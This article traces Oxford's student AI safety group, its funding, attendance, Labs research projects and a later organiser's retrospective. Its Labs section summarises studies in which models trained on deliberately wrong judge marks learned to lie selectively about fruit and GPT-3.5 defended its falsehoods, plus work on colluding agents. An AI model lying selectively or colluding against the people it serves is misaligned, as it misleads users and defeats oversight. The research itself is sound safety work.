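# OxAI Safety Hub and its Labs: what Oxford's student AI safety group tried, reported and learned

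## What was the OxAI Safety Hub, and what did its founders report in 2022?

The OxAI Safety Hub was a student group at the University of Oxford that introduced students to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Students founded it in January 2022 within OxAI, the university's student society for artificial intelligence. The Hub focused on technical AI safety, which is research on how to train AI systems, test them and understand what goes on inside them. It held talks and socials, ran reading groups, and set up small research projects called Labs, where students worked under a researcher's light supervision.

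In mid-2022, university students usually came across AI safety through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. Perhaps 16 university groups ran substantial AI safety activities, and most of them were EA clubs. The Oxford founders chose an AI society instead, because its members had already shown an interest in the technology. A computer science student who has never heard of EA has little reason to open an email about it.

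Two present-day organisations, LASR Labs and the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI), trace back to the Hub. LASR Labs grew out of the Hub's research projects. A separate organisation called AI Safety Hub, which Julia Karbing directed, took up the idea of supervised student research and ran AI Safety Hub Labs in summer 2023. *Five projects from AI Safety Hub Labs 2023* (2023) describes the programme, which lasted 12 weeks and had teams of three to five people. In 2024 it became LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs), which is full-time and paid. The student group stayed in Oxford. By 2024 it was called OxAI Safety and Governance, and that summer it became independent of the AI society and took the name OAISI.

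### The early grants

Five early grants from two funders came to about $323,000. Less than 4% of that went to the student group itself.

In June 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for work that might affect humanity's long-run prospects, decided to grant $60,000 to Julia Karbing for paid internships in which Oxford students would try supervised AI safety research. The one-line entry in the fund's payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), doesn't mention OxAI or the Hub, and it doesn't give the number of interns or any results. The Hub was arranging projects with Oxford researchers that summer, so the money very probably paid students on those projects, but this is an inference from the timing and the wording of the entry.

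Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a small grant of £10,540 (about $11,622) to Catherine Brewer, one of the group's student organisers, to support the OxAI Safety Hub. That conversion implies a rate of about $1.10 to the pound, which fits the few weeks of September and October 2022 when sterling had slumped. Oddly, given how the Hub recruited, the funder filed the grant under growing the effective altruism community rather than under risks from AI. Brewer went to work for the funder in July 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *Catherine Brewer* page.

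Karbing's organisation, AI Safety Hub, received far more. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $203,959 for its initial development costs and for hiring contractors. Karbing also held Open Philanthropy's Century Fellowship. The funder gave a further £37,359 (about $47,359) for the Safety Labs programme, which would match students with mentors, and in announcing that grant it dated its earlier support to September 2022. Other records of Open Philanthropy's giving date the Safety Labs grant to November 2022 and list higher amounts: $63,839 for Safety Labs and $235,000 for the start-up costs.

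### The September 2022 post

The founders published *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* on effective altruism's online forum in the week of 19 September 2022, for other people who might want to start such a group. It summarises, in less than a page, a much longer document on their approach, reflections and recommendations.

The founders later added a notice at the top of the post saying that they no longer endorsed everything in it and that their objectives and thinking had changed significantly. When a reader remarked that the link to the longer document did not work, one of the organisers, who posts as Wilkin1234, replied that the team had decided to make it private after posting. Each of the post's five takeaways has a "see more" pointer to that document, so the public can read the conclusions but not the arguments behind them. The founders did not specify in the notice which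 conclusions they had dropped, but they wrote in a footnote that they were reconsidering the objective and did not necessarily endorse it.

That objective was to get more and better technical people to pursue careers in AI safety research. The founders worked backwards from it to plan a series of activities, each more demanding than the last. A talk on AI safety drew a broad audience. People who liked the talk could then meet the organisers and each other at a social. Those who wanted to go further could join a reading group, and those who wanted to try research could join a Lab.

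The reading groups followed AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), a course that Richard Ngo, then an AI governance researcher at OpenAI, first put together in January 2021. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Each week, participants did about two and a half hours of reading and exercises, then met for an hour and a half in groups of four to six with a discussion leader. They began with an introduction to machine learning and the argument that AGI could be catastrophic. Later weeks covered proposed remedies, such as training a system on human judgements of its behaviour and finding ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Participants didn't need a background in computing.

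### Recruiting through AI

Three of the founders' five takeaways were about recruitment. Launching within an AI group rather than an EA group had worked well for them. Publicity aimed at people interested in AI had reached a much larger technical audience than earlier publicity aimed at people interested in EA or in longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things anyone can do. They had also found it surprisingly easy to interest people in AI safety without appealing to EA or longtermism.

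The case for this is that effective altruism comes with moral commitments, and a student who rejects them, or is bored by them, may never consider whether AI systems are safe. But someone can hold no particular view about charity or about people who will live in a thousand years and still worry that a powerful system will do something its makers did not intend.

It is harder to tell how much the choice of parent society contributed. The founders gave no attendance figure for the earlier EA publicity, so there is no baseline for "much larger". They also changed the host society and the main subject of the publicity at the same time. At Georgia Tech in Atlanta, an EA club ran the same AGISF course for 33 people between February and April 2022, and about 30 of them had no earlier involvement with the club. The club had advertised the course widely on university mailing lists as a chance to discuss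 current research in deep learning, and it gave away a book. An EA club could evidently reach students outside EA if it advertised AI. This is consistent with the Oxford finding about publicity, but it makes the finding about the host society look weaker.

The group drew a self-selected audience of people "interested in AI". The founders said this had narrowed the range of thinking among those who came, and that they were trying to improve it. In 2022, people starting such groups were also already discussing the worry that students who came because AI excited them might leave just as excited and go on to build more powerful systems. The Oxford figures don't show how often that happened.

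### What the attendance figures allow

The founders held nine speaker events, with between 24 and 73 people at each. Total attendance was therefore between 265, if one event drew 73 and the other eight drew 24, and 608, if one drew 24 and the rest drew 73. These totals count a student once for every talk they attended. The number of different people could be as low as 73, in the unlikely event that the largest audience included everyone who ever came. The opening talk drew about 70 people, close to the maximum, and the audience of 24 came later. The range doesn't show whether attendance fell steadily or one talk happened to clash with something else.

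On average, 69% of the audience had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), according to the founders' surveys. The founders did not say how many people answered. Counting everyone in STEM as "technical" is also generous, since STEM includes biologists who have never written a program as well as doctoral students in machine learning.

For AGISF, 65 people signed up across 11 cohorts, or about six to a cohort, which is the top of the size the course was meant for. Of these, 57%, or about 37 people, had STEM backgrounds. That share is lower than at the talks, which is surprising for a sequence meant to find future technical researchers, since the less technical students might have been expected to drop out as the commitment grew. The gap may come from the measurement, because the figure for the talks averages survey answers over nine evenings, while the AGISF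 figure counts sign-ups. Or perhaps a discussion course that required no programming appealed to philosophers and historians as much as to engineers. That would not be a failure of the course, though it would fit poorly with the stated objective.

Signing up is also the step that takes the least effort. The course asked for around four hours a week on top of an Oxford degree, and the founders did not report how many of the 65 people who signed up finished it, or even came to the second meeting. Without those figures, the sign-ups are a measure of the publicity's reach and little evidence of how well the teaching worked.

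Only one figure in the post concerns what anyone did after the Hub's events. At least two people who took part that summer in MLAB, an intensive machine learning bootcamp run by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, had never encountered AI safety or EA before attending the Hub's events in the spring. The hard question for any recruiting effort is what participants would have done without it. These two are fairly good evidence of a real effect, because they had not heard of the field in January and were training for it by summer. Still, anyone able to win a place on such a course might well have found the field a year later anyway. Two people is also a small number against several hundred attendances, even allowing for the "at least". The founders had no comparison group, such as similar students who had applied too late for a place, to help them estimate the Hub's effect.

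### Socials and Labs

The founders also thought that much of the value of the talks came from the friendly socials afterwards. They said many people stayed for these, but did not report how many. Their view of the socials is plausible, because listening to a talk does not by itself introduce anyone to a supervisor or future collaborator. It suggests that organisers should plan the social as carefully as they choose the speaker.

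Labs was the most ambitious part of the sequence. The founders wrote that the model seemed effective both for developing students and for producing research, and that it took the expert supervisor about one hour a week. That comes to about eight hours over an eight-week Oxford term, less than many academics spend on a single undergraduate dissertation.

If one researcher can guide a student team in an hour a week, the same few supervisors can help considerably more students. That matters if the field lacks experienced supervisors, and there was good reason to think so in 2022. SERI MATS was an eight-week programme that paired newcomers with established alignment researchers. In explaining a $316,000 grant to it, Bergal and colleagues recalled that junior researchers had very few chances to try such work when the programme began. Many found a mentor through a cold email or a meeting at a conference.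 The programme generally had far more qualified applicants than places.

Students also need a question of manageable size, help when their code breaks, and someone who notices when a team has stopped meeting. In the Oxford model, that work presumably fell to the organisers, and the Hub had help from full-time staff who had already graduated. The founders' figure leaves out their hours. A student society that copied the one-hour arrangement would also need someone to do this work.

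The post gives no figures to support the word "effective". It doesn't count projects started or finished, or students, and it reports no papers and no before-and-after measure of skill. In a comment on another writer's proposal for student research projects, Wilkin1234 said that the Oxford projects had been great for students "later in the pipeline" and fun to run, and that projects of this kind could also help less confident students see that they were able to contribute. Those are different groups, and a programme may serve one much better than the other. A student who has already taken the reading course and decided on a research career needs practice and a reference, while a hesitant student needs a first success, which is harder to promise with eight hours of expert attention.

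### The same problem in British Columbia

The co-founders of UBC AI Safety, at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver, later collected some of the evidence that the Oxford founders did not report. Lucy and Josh decided to start the group after a workshop in May 2024 and described its first academic year in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*. They had hoped to get one to three students excited, but about 50 people took part in their programmes and more than 150 joined the group's online chat. Their introductory course drew 58 applications in its first term, and they accepted 32 people. The Oxford finding that students are easy to interest therefore held up in a different city two years later, after chatbots had made AI widely known.

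Careers changed much less. The founders knew of about seven former participants now working in AI safety, and guessed that the group had helped cause at least some of those decisions. That compares well with one of their original goals, to get at least four people into the field within two years. Josh, who wrote this part of the assessment, was still disappointed. He had given some credence to the idea that students think so little about their careers that a strong argument about AI risk would redirect many of them. Any plan to lead students from a talk to a research career, including Oxford's, relies on a similar idea.

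He had also tested it by asking participants in the introductory course to rate, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The mean was 3.41 among the 22 people who answered in the opening session and 3.69 among the 16 who answered in the seventh. The median stayed at 3.5. The small rise in the mean may not show that anyone changed their mind, because the answers were anonymous and fewer people gave them the second time. If all 16 were among the original 22, and the six who were missing had averaged about 2.7 at the start, the average among those who stayed would not have changed.

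Lucy and Josh suggested several reasons why interest did not turn into action. Paid jobs in the field are few and competitive, so the career does not feel attainable. Some students have families to satisfy or debts to pay. It can also take months or years for someone to absorb an argument about AI risk well enough to change their life plans for it, and a seven-meeting course ends long before then.

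Their attempts at student research are the most relevant to Labs. They twice invited people from the introductory course to do short projects. The first time, during a mid-term break, a few people expressed interest but nobody did a project. The second was a small hackathon, held without mentors in the week before final examinations, and two people came. Bad timing explains some of the low turnout. The founders also pointed to a shortage of academics at their university interested in AI safety and the lack of any significant AI safety organisation in the city. Oxford, by contrast, had AI safety researchers within walking distance, and the Hub could ask them for an hour a week.

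## What research came out of Labs, and what became of the programme?

Two programmes of very different size shared the name Labs. The student group's Labs took about five hours a week for eight weeks, or about 40 hours in total. The AI Safety Hub Labs lasted 12 weeks and could be done part-time or full-time. A participant working 40 hours a week would have spent 480 hours on it, about twelve times as many.

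Each summer team had a senior safety researcher as supervisor and a manager from AI Safety Hub. Teams aimed to write a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review) in the style of a machine learning conference or workshop paper. AI Safety Hub did not have the money to pay participants. Many people cannot afford three months of unpaid research, although at least one participant, Felix Hofstätter, had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund for part of the summer. The programme was open to people outside Oxford. One participant was at Columbia University in New York, and three of the four students on another team described themselves as independent.

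Nobody appears to have published an account of the paid Oxford internships of 2022. There is no public list of interns or projects, and no paper credits the scheme. The student group's term-time projects left no clear record either, so the documented research begins with the five teams of 2023.

### Catching a model in a lie

One team studied deception in language models. *Tall Tales at Different Scales* (Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as intentionally causing another agent to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe. To apply this definition to a language model, researchers need a way to work out what the model believes, and asking it is not enough because it may lie.

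The team therefore compared a model's answers with its choices. In one scenario, a man needs to eat more potassium, and the model must suggest either a banana or an apple. A model that picks the banana is acting as if bananas have more potassium, whatever it answers when asked directly. On small sets of test questions, larger models and models given more computing time to reason were more consistent in both their answers and their choices.

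The team then trained a judge model to mark answers to questions about a short passage, deliberately teaching it to mark answers about fruit the wrong way round. Other models that the team trained on these marks learned to give false answers about fruit while staying more truthful on other subjects. Larger models did this more selectively and needed fewer of the judge's mistakes to learn it. When all the training questions were about fruit, the false answers spread to every subject. GPT-3.5 also stood by its false answers when the team asked whether it was sure, although nobody had trained it to do so.

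A false answer could be a mistake, so the team also changed the passages. GPT-3.5 answered that apples were high in potassium after a passage describing them as low in it, and that they were a poor source after a passage with the opposite claim. The model contradicted the passage both times, so it had to be using the passage's content.

This is a clever test, but the team reported it as a collection of examples and measured only the falsehoods at scale. In one example that pointed the other way, the model claimed that bananas are green, then recommended an apple to someone who wanted to paint something yellow, as if it believed its own claim. The team argued only informally that the models intended to deceive. They also assumed that the models could not pretend to be aligned during testing, the kind of deception many safety researchers fear most.

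### Contrast-Consistent Search

Another team looked for a representation of truth in a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, searches for a direction in those numbers that separates true statements from false ones, without using any examples labelled true or false. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

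Take the question "Are cats mammals?" A researcher gives the model the question followed by "Yes", then the same question followed by "No", and records the activations each time. The researcher rescales the "Yes" activations and the "No" activations separately, so that the method cannot succeed merely by detecting which word is there. A simple classifier, known as a probe, then gives each version a score between 0 and 1. If y is the score for "Yes" and n is the score for "No", the loss for that pair, which training tries to make as small as possible, is:

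(1 − y − n)² + (the smaller of y and n)²

The first bracket is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by scoring everything 0.5, so the rest of the formula penalises scores near 0.5.

| Score for "Yes" | Score for "No" | Penalty for inconsistency | Penalty for fence-sitting | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
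| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probe in the bottom row assigns probability 1 to "cats are not mammals", yet its loss is perfect. The formula makes the probe's outputs confident and consistent, but something else has to determine which output means "true".

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) showed in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* that the probe's final classification depends only on the displacement between the two activations in a pair, so true statements do not have to cluster in one region. They also advised against treating the probe's scores as probabilities. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the scores implied much greater confidence when the probe read a part of the model where it was right 52% of the time than when it read a part where it was right 98% of the time.

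They then tried to describe what CCS is in effect looking for. Along any candidate direction, each pair of activations becomes a pair of numbers. The team's alternative, the Midpoint-Displacement loss, is:

λ × (average squared sum) − (1 − λ) × (average squared difference)

The sum of the two numbers is twice their midpoint, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1 that balances the two aims. If λ is 0.5 and a pair lands at 2 and −1, the sum is 1, the difference is 3, and the loss is 0.5 × 1² − 0.5 × 3² = −4. If another direction puts the same pair at 5 and 4, the loss is 0.5 × 9² − 0.5 × 1² = 40. Training therefore favours directions that push the two halves of each pair apart while keeping the midpoints close to zero. Because the rescaled activations average zero, keeping the midpoints close to zero also reduces their variance.

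CCS has a similar bias because the function it uses to turn numbers into scores flattens out at both ends. The function turns 5 and 4 into 0.99 and 0.98, but turns 2 and −1 into 0.88 and 0.27.

The experiments supported this account fairly well. The team compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. With λ set to imitate CCS, the new loss produced directions with an average similarity of 0.63 to those of CCS, while separate runs of CCS had a similarity of only 0.78 to each other. With λ set for accuracy instead, the new probes were right 75.6% of the time on average, compared with 71.1% for CCS, 63.9% for a randomly chosen direction and 86.7% for a probe trained on labelled examples.

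However, the team found the accurate setting by trying different values of λ and checking the results against the correct answers, which weakens the method's claim to be unsupervised. CCS is attractive because people may one day want to check a model's knowledge on questions they cannot answer themselves, and they would then have no correct answers to tune with. Some of the 4.5-point improvement may also come from the labels rather than the better formula. Choosing a single setting uses much less information from the labels than training a fully supervised probe, and Fry and colleagues suggested that a handful of labelled examples might be enough to choose it, or that one value might work across datasets. They left both ideas for later work.

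### Rewards and what they teach

The other three teams worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward. The usual reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the most recent step. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared Markovian reward with 16 other formalisms, or ways of specifying a goal. They treated a goal as a ranking of policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. One formalism can express another if it can produce every ranking that the other can, in every environment. For each of the 289 ordered pairs of the 17 formalisms, the team proved whether the first can express the second.

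One example is the goal of making some outcome at least 50% likely, with no preference for going higher. No scheme that simply gives each possible history a value and maximises the average can express this. If the outcome is worth more than the alternatives, a policy that makes it 90% likely always beats one that makes it 50% likely. Linear temporal logic, which states goals as formulas such as "eventually reach the door", cannot rank three policies as good, better and best when nothing is random, because a formula is either true or false of a given history.

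The paper does not arrange all 17 formalisms into a total preorder (a ranking in which any two items are comparable), although AI Safety Hub's summary said the team had done so. Five of the formalisms can each express goals that none of the other four can, which is more useful to know when choosing between them. The team considered only policies that depend solely on the current state. They did not test how hard each formalism is to use, but suspected that the most expressive ones are generally impractical.

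A model can learn the wrong rule even from a good reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue film reviews. The model earned a reward for positive text if the film's rating was above 6 out of 10, and for negative text otherwise. The word "review" tended to appear alongside high ratings in the training data, so the model could do well by relying on the word and ignoring the rating. The team built several similar tasks and measured how easily the model could detect the right clue and the misleading one before fine-tuning.

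When the right clue was easy to detect, the model relied on it even if the training data gave no reason to prefer it. When the right clue was harder to detect, the model needed more counterexamples, in which the misleading clue appeared alone. To get good results on such cases, counterexamples had to make up 1% of the training data in one task, 5% in the ratings task and 50% in a task about counting spaces. Results were mixed for prompts that had only the right clue, a combination the model had never seen in training. The team tested one misleading clue at a time and left out runs in which training had failed. Their largest model had 774 million parameters, so the results are weak evidence about whether such training could make a powerful model deceptive, which was the team's underlying concern.

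The remaining team studied collusion, in which agents benefit together at someone else's expense. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Two shops that agree to keep prices high are cooperating in this way, at their customers' expense. In *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues formally defined collusion for learning agents that see only part of their surroundings. They also proposed three ways of changing a repeated prisoner's dilemma that provably reduce collusion, and tested them on simple learning agents. They left more complex games and the cost of the changes to future work.

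*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) still treats their definition as a standard one, but criticises it for requiring exact knowledge of every agent's incentives, which is hard to obtain for agents built on language models.

### Publications and careers

When AI Safety Hub published its summary, workshops at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted the papers on collusion, CCS and fine-tuning, and the other two were under review. Subramani and colleagues later presented theirs as a poster at ICLR 2024, another leading conference, so four of the five teams had a paper accepted. Workshops generally take shorter and less finished work than the main conferences, but this is still a good record for 12 weeks. AI Safety Hub said it was pleasantly surprised by the quality.

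The supervisors deserve some of the credit. Francis Rhys Ward had already published the definition of deception that Hofstätter's team used, and Joar Skalse had already shown that Markov rewards cannot express certain goals, so their teams could start from a working framework. A student group that copied the format without supervisors who had research questions ready would probably achieve less.

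The deception project is not in the count of four, but it did reach other researchers. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of work on persuasion and deception, describes the fruit experiment. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), a later paper that Ward led, credits two of the team, Louis Thomson and Patrik Bartak, with early experiments that did not make the final version.

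Thomson later joined the committee of OAISI, the student group's successor, while taking a master's degree in computer science and philosophy at Oxford. He lists the deception work on his OAISI profile, then a project on games that model the control of AI, then one on cooperation between agents. Hofstätter moved to Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and has since supervised a team at LASR Labs, the programme he took part in under its old name.

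In April 2024, about seven months after the summer, LASR Labs reported that three people from the 2023 cohort were working at the UK government's AI Safety Institute and one on OpenAI's team for testing dangerous capabilities. These four were among 22 participants in the five teams. Several others were still working with their supervisors or doing safety research in doctoral programmes. Thomson and Hofstätter are easy to trace because they stayed in the field, but these sources would not show participants who left it after the summer.

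### LASR Labs and the 90% figure

The first round under the new name, in summer 2024, covered participants' travel and weekday meals. That October, Robertson (2024), in *[AI safety research programme] LASR Labs*, advertised a 13-week round with £11,000 for each participant, and the programme has kept roughly that format since. Participants spend a week assessing possible projects, then 12 weeks writing a paper in teams of three or four. They work in a shared office alongside several AI safety organisations. The July to October 2026 round still paid £11,000, and the one due to start in January 2027 pays £15,000.

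The papers have also reached more selective venues, with NeurIPS accepting half of those from the spring 2025 cohort. LASR Labs counts three papers in all at the main NeurIPS conference that year, including one the organisers chose for a talk. It also counts a best paper award at a workshop of ICML, another major conference.

LASR Labs also says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Employment is a sensible measure, since Open Philanthropy, one of its funders, describes the programme's purpose as helping people move into full-time AI safety careers. But the figure is published without the number of alumni, the share who replied, or how long after the programme the data was collected. It is also unclear whether a doctorate or a three-month contract counts as work in the field.

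Selection is a bigger problem. Joe Hardie, co-director of Arcadia Impact, which runs LASR Labs, said in an interview with Gergő Gaspar that one round had drawn about 500 applications. Staff reviewed CVs and written answers, then set a coding test and finally held interviews. Hardie said participants typically already understood AI safety well and were fairly motivated by it, and many had taken a course such as AGISF. The winter 2026 round had six supervisors. If each took one team of three or four, there would be 18 to 24 places, about 4–5% of 500 applicants.

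LASR Labs says it suits people who want to join a technical safety team within a year. If it picks the strongest 20 or so from hundreds of such people, most of them will probably find jobs in AI safety whether or not the programme teaches them anything. If 80% would have done so anyway, the 90% figure would mean that the programme changed the outcome for ten people in every hundred. Nobody has published an estimate of how many would have found these jobs without the programme, and without one the 90% figure is weak evidence of the programme's effect.

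There are reasons to think the programme has some effect. Many of its papers would probably not exist without it, and a published paper is useful evidence for an employer. Past participants include people with doctorates in chemistry or physics who had never worked on AI safety, and it is less obvious that they would have entered the field without it. The programme may also start some careers a year earlier, which a count of alumni in the field would not show.

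LASR Labs could test this with records it must already have, by following up applicants who reached the final interview but narrowly missed a place. If 85% of them now work in AI safety, the programme adds little to people's chances of a job in the field, but if only 40% do, it probably adds a lot. Some probably went to a similar programme such as MATS instead, so the comparison would measure what LASR Labs adds over the alternatives rather than over no programme, which is more useful to a funder choosing between programmes.

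## What did a later organiser say went wrong?

The founders thought their first months had gone pretty well, but a later organiser, who ran the group for a year and posts as cb, was much more critical of it. cb published *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group* on the EA Forum on 26 February 2025 for *Draft Amnesty Week (2025)*, an event that invited users to post rough or incomplete writing.

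cb did not say which academic year they were describing. The group was still a team within OxAI, and cb had inherited a plan from the year before. The group began in January 2022, and OAISI's *About Us* page dates the split from OxAI to summer 2024, so the year was either 2022–23 or 2023–24. cb also wished that the group had started preparing new leaders a year before they took over. This slightly favours 2023–24, since there was no group in autumn 2021.

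*What posts would you like someone to write?* (Tremlett, 2025) collected ideas for the week, and a team that works with university groups suggested "Mistakes you made as a university group organiser". cb replied there that the list had inspired the post. Someone who answers a request for mistakes will naturally leave out most of what went well, so the post is a poor guide to how good the year was overall.

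cb was open about other limits. They had not shown the post to anyone who helped run the group, and warned that those people might disagree completely. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped write much of it. cb was also looking back at least eight months after the year had ended, and gave no figures for attendance, completed projects or careers. The post drew no comments, so none of the other organisers confirmed or disputed it there. cb is a good witness to what running the group felt like. Their claims about what would have worked better are guesses, though often sensible ones.

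### Planning back from an ideal

cb listed six main mistakes, roughly from most to least important. The first was to plan backwards. They pictured a great outcome, worked out which activities would lead to it, and then tried to run them all. They spent little time on what they and their team were good at. They were also wildly optimistic about how long everything would take. cb felt overstretched and incompetent all year, and the group did many things to an acceptable standard and few to a high one.

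cb enjoyed hosting reading groups, informal discussions, research sprints and co-working sessions, but found logistics, talks and very general introductory socials stressful. Looking back, cb would have treated skill and enthusiasm as limited resources, like time or money, and planned around them.

This contradicts the founders' advice. In a footnote to *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group*, they told other organisers to start from an objective and work backwards. A committee needs an objective to decide whether a research sprint is worth more than another social. But working backwards produces a list of everything that might help, with no limit on its length. A committee could instead start with the activities it can run well and use the objective to choose among them.

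Planning forwards also has a weakness, because if nobody on the committee likes running introductory events, a plan based on the committee's tastes may leave newcomers with no way to get involved. The group then needs to find someone who does, and cb's second mistake concerned how hard such people were to find.

### Too few people who want to organise

cb took over mainly because it seemed that nobody else would. They were already busy and stressed, and did not feel well suited to the job or excited about it. They suspected that this made organising less fun for the rest of the team. It was also, cb wrote, "totally predictable".

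The group set out to gather technically able students who wanted to do AI safety research. When it needed new leaders, it had plenty of these students, but most were disorganised and all found research cooler and higher-status than community building. cb did not consider themselves good at organising or management, but was still among the best candidates.

The group's plan made this shortage likely. It led students from talks to reading groups to Labs, and at each step the people who carried on were those most interested in research. The most committed members therefore had the most to lose by organising. Tasks such as booking rooms help other people do research, but they take time away from a Labs project that might lead to a paper or a reference from a supervisor. A student group also loses its leaders every year or two as they graduate, so it has to solve this problem repeatedly.

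cb suggested several remedies:

- The committee could cut the group down to what people actually wanted to lead, state openly which activities it would not run, and set a low bar for success.
- Members could each take full charge of something they cared about, in small teams that mostly ran themselves. The group had drifted towards this arrangement, and cb thought it should have gone further and done so deliberately.
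- From the first day, the group could make room for people who enjoy organising.
- cb could have asked Oxford's effective altruism group for help. They had held back because it felt embarrassing and might be a burden, but the people they asked could simply have said no.

The third remedy deals with the cause most directly. The group would look from the start for people who want to organise, for instance by asking at the first social who would like to run the next one. Asking the EA group was probably the easiest option. The founders had found it useful to recruit through an AI society, and they could have borrowed an experienced organiser from another club without changing their publicity.

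cb thought that the handover to their own successor went very well, and put this down to luck. That seems fair. A group needs only one willing and capable person each year, so it can look healthy for several years while having nobody in reserve. Lucy and Josh also had difficulty finding successors for their group in British Columbia. The people who eventually took over planned to join the Pathfinder Fellowship, which had helped the two founders apply for funding, plan the year and set up systems. Training of this kind makes the job less daunting, though someone has to want the job first.

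### Copying last year's plan

The third mistake was to keep the previous year's plan without much thought. Carrying out an existing plan was easier than designing one, and cb assumed that smarter people had already worked out what to do. But cb later decided that this assumption was wrong, because organisers had not tried many approaches to building AI safety groups, and a completely different one might have suited Oxford better.

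The founders were less confident in the plan than cb thought. Their notice withdrawing full endorsement is undated, so they may have changed their minds before or after cb took over. Either way, one year of talks and reading groups was little evidence for treating the plan as settled.

cb argued that an organiser should think a plan through even if they end up agreeing with it. Someone who has worked out the reasons for a plan feels that it is theirs, and cb believed they would have had more energy for a group they had shaped. This is hard to test, but it fits with what cb said about their colleagues. They thought the group's biggest successes came from other people who had each taken on one thing they loved.

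To make this kind of thinking easier, cb recommended a pre-mortem. The committee imagines that the year is over and the group was mediocre even though every activity ran as planned, and everyone suggests why. People who would hesitate to criticise a plan may find it easier to explain an imagined failure. cb also wished they had asked for feedback from organisers at other universities who felt free to criticise.

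*AI safety university organizing* is a larger retrospective that compares several groups. The researchers approached organisers from 11 universities and received written retrospectives from seven. They turned the main points into 21 claims about running a group, and around 15 organisers voted for or against each one at a workshop. The Oxford committee could have voted on cb's lessons in the same way in an evening, which would have shown whether the others remembered the year as cb did.

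Strategy had also felt frightening because the stakes seemed so high. cb thought the committee could have lowered them by avoiding long commitments, keeping roles loose and agreeing in advance when to review the whole plan. But elsewhere in the post, cb blamed vague responsibilities and occasional check-ins for confusion and forgotten work, and wished they had chosen either clearly defined roles or small teams that each ran an entire area. A role can satisfy both pieces of advice by making clear who is responsible for the work while leaving that person free to decide how to do it.

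### Too many audiences, too many talks

cb had wanted the group to appeal to philosophers, social scientists, economists, engineers and theoretical computer scientists all at once. The founders had worried that their audience thought too much alike, so the ambition is understandable. But the group did not have the resources for it, and cb believed that it served many audiences in a mediocre way when it could have served one very well.

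The weekly talks were cb's main example of wasted effort. They felt like a lot of work to organise, and cb came to doubt that they were worth it. Most of the highly engaged members were very excited about socials with no talk beforehand. cb was slow to act on this, partly because of the effort already spent on the talks (the sunk cost fallacy). The group collected metrics and feedback but hadn't decided what results would make it change its plans, and cb carried on despite feeling vaguely dissatisfied.

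A threshold set in advance would have helped. As an invented example, suppose each talk takes six hours to organise, not counting the social afterwards, so eight talks in an eight-week term take 48 hours. Before term, the committee agrees to book only three speakers and to arrange five more talks only if the third attracts at least ten people who have never come to an event before. The first talk attracts 40 newcomers, the second 15 and the third four, so the committee doesn't arrange the other five.

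Without the rule, the committee might see 35 people at the third talk and carry on, even though most of them are regulars who would have come to a social anyway. With the rule, it books no more talks that term, keeps the socials and saves 30 hours. Once the group has chosen a date and a figure, its organisers can also get on with the work until then instead of having the same argument every week, which cb saw as a large part of the benefit.

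The rule counts newcomers because talks are probably most useful for attracting them. Engaged members have already joined, so their enthusiasm for socials is weak evidence about what would attract a stranger. A student who knows nobody in the group may find it easier to go to a lecture than a party. cb would therefore have kept two or three talks. One would not be enough, because the first term at Oxford is crowded and students often miss events in the first two weeks.

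The group could easily have checked whether the talks mattered to everyone else by holding a social without a talk every other week and comparing the turnout. It would also have needed to decide who would host the extra socials, since cb disliked hosting introductory ones.

cb shared the founders' high opinion of the socials, and concluded that the group could drop most of the talks. The two accounts differ more about how well the whole model worked, and part of the reason is that their authors judged it by different things. The founders had turnout and sign-ups in mind, while cb was thinking about the quality of the activities and what they cost the people running them. A group can fill a lecture room every week and still wear out its committee. The founders were also running their own plan while it was new, with help from full-time staff, and cb inherited it. cb published none of the metrics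 the group had collected, so it is impossible to tell whether turnout had fallen as well.

### Dull jobs and low motivation

The fifth mistake was in managing other students. They were cb's equals, had their own degrees to finish, and hadn't signed up to have cb as a boss. Delegating interesting work was surprisingly easy, because people were happy to take charge of projects they liked and did them very well. But somebody also had to put up posters, set up rooms, keep attendance lists, send emails and deal with the university. cb was reluctant to hand out these unpleasant jobs and often ended up doing them.

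cb's remedy was a shared list of recurring tasks, on something as simple as a Trello board, with a fair way of dividing them up. A group that adopts cb's small independent teams would need such a list even more. If everyone runs the part they love, nobody has chosen the posters.

cb's sixth mistake was hiding how they felt. After about a month, they were no longer especially excited about the group's work, but they kept going out of obligation and were always catching up. They found this very hard to discuss with the other organisers, because it felt like a personal failure and they believed people were relying on them.

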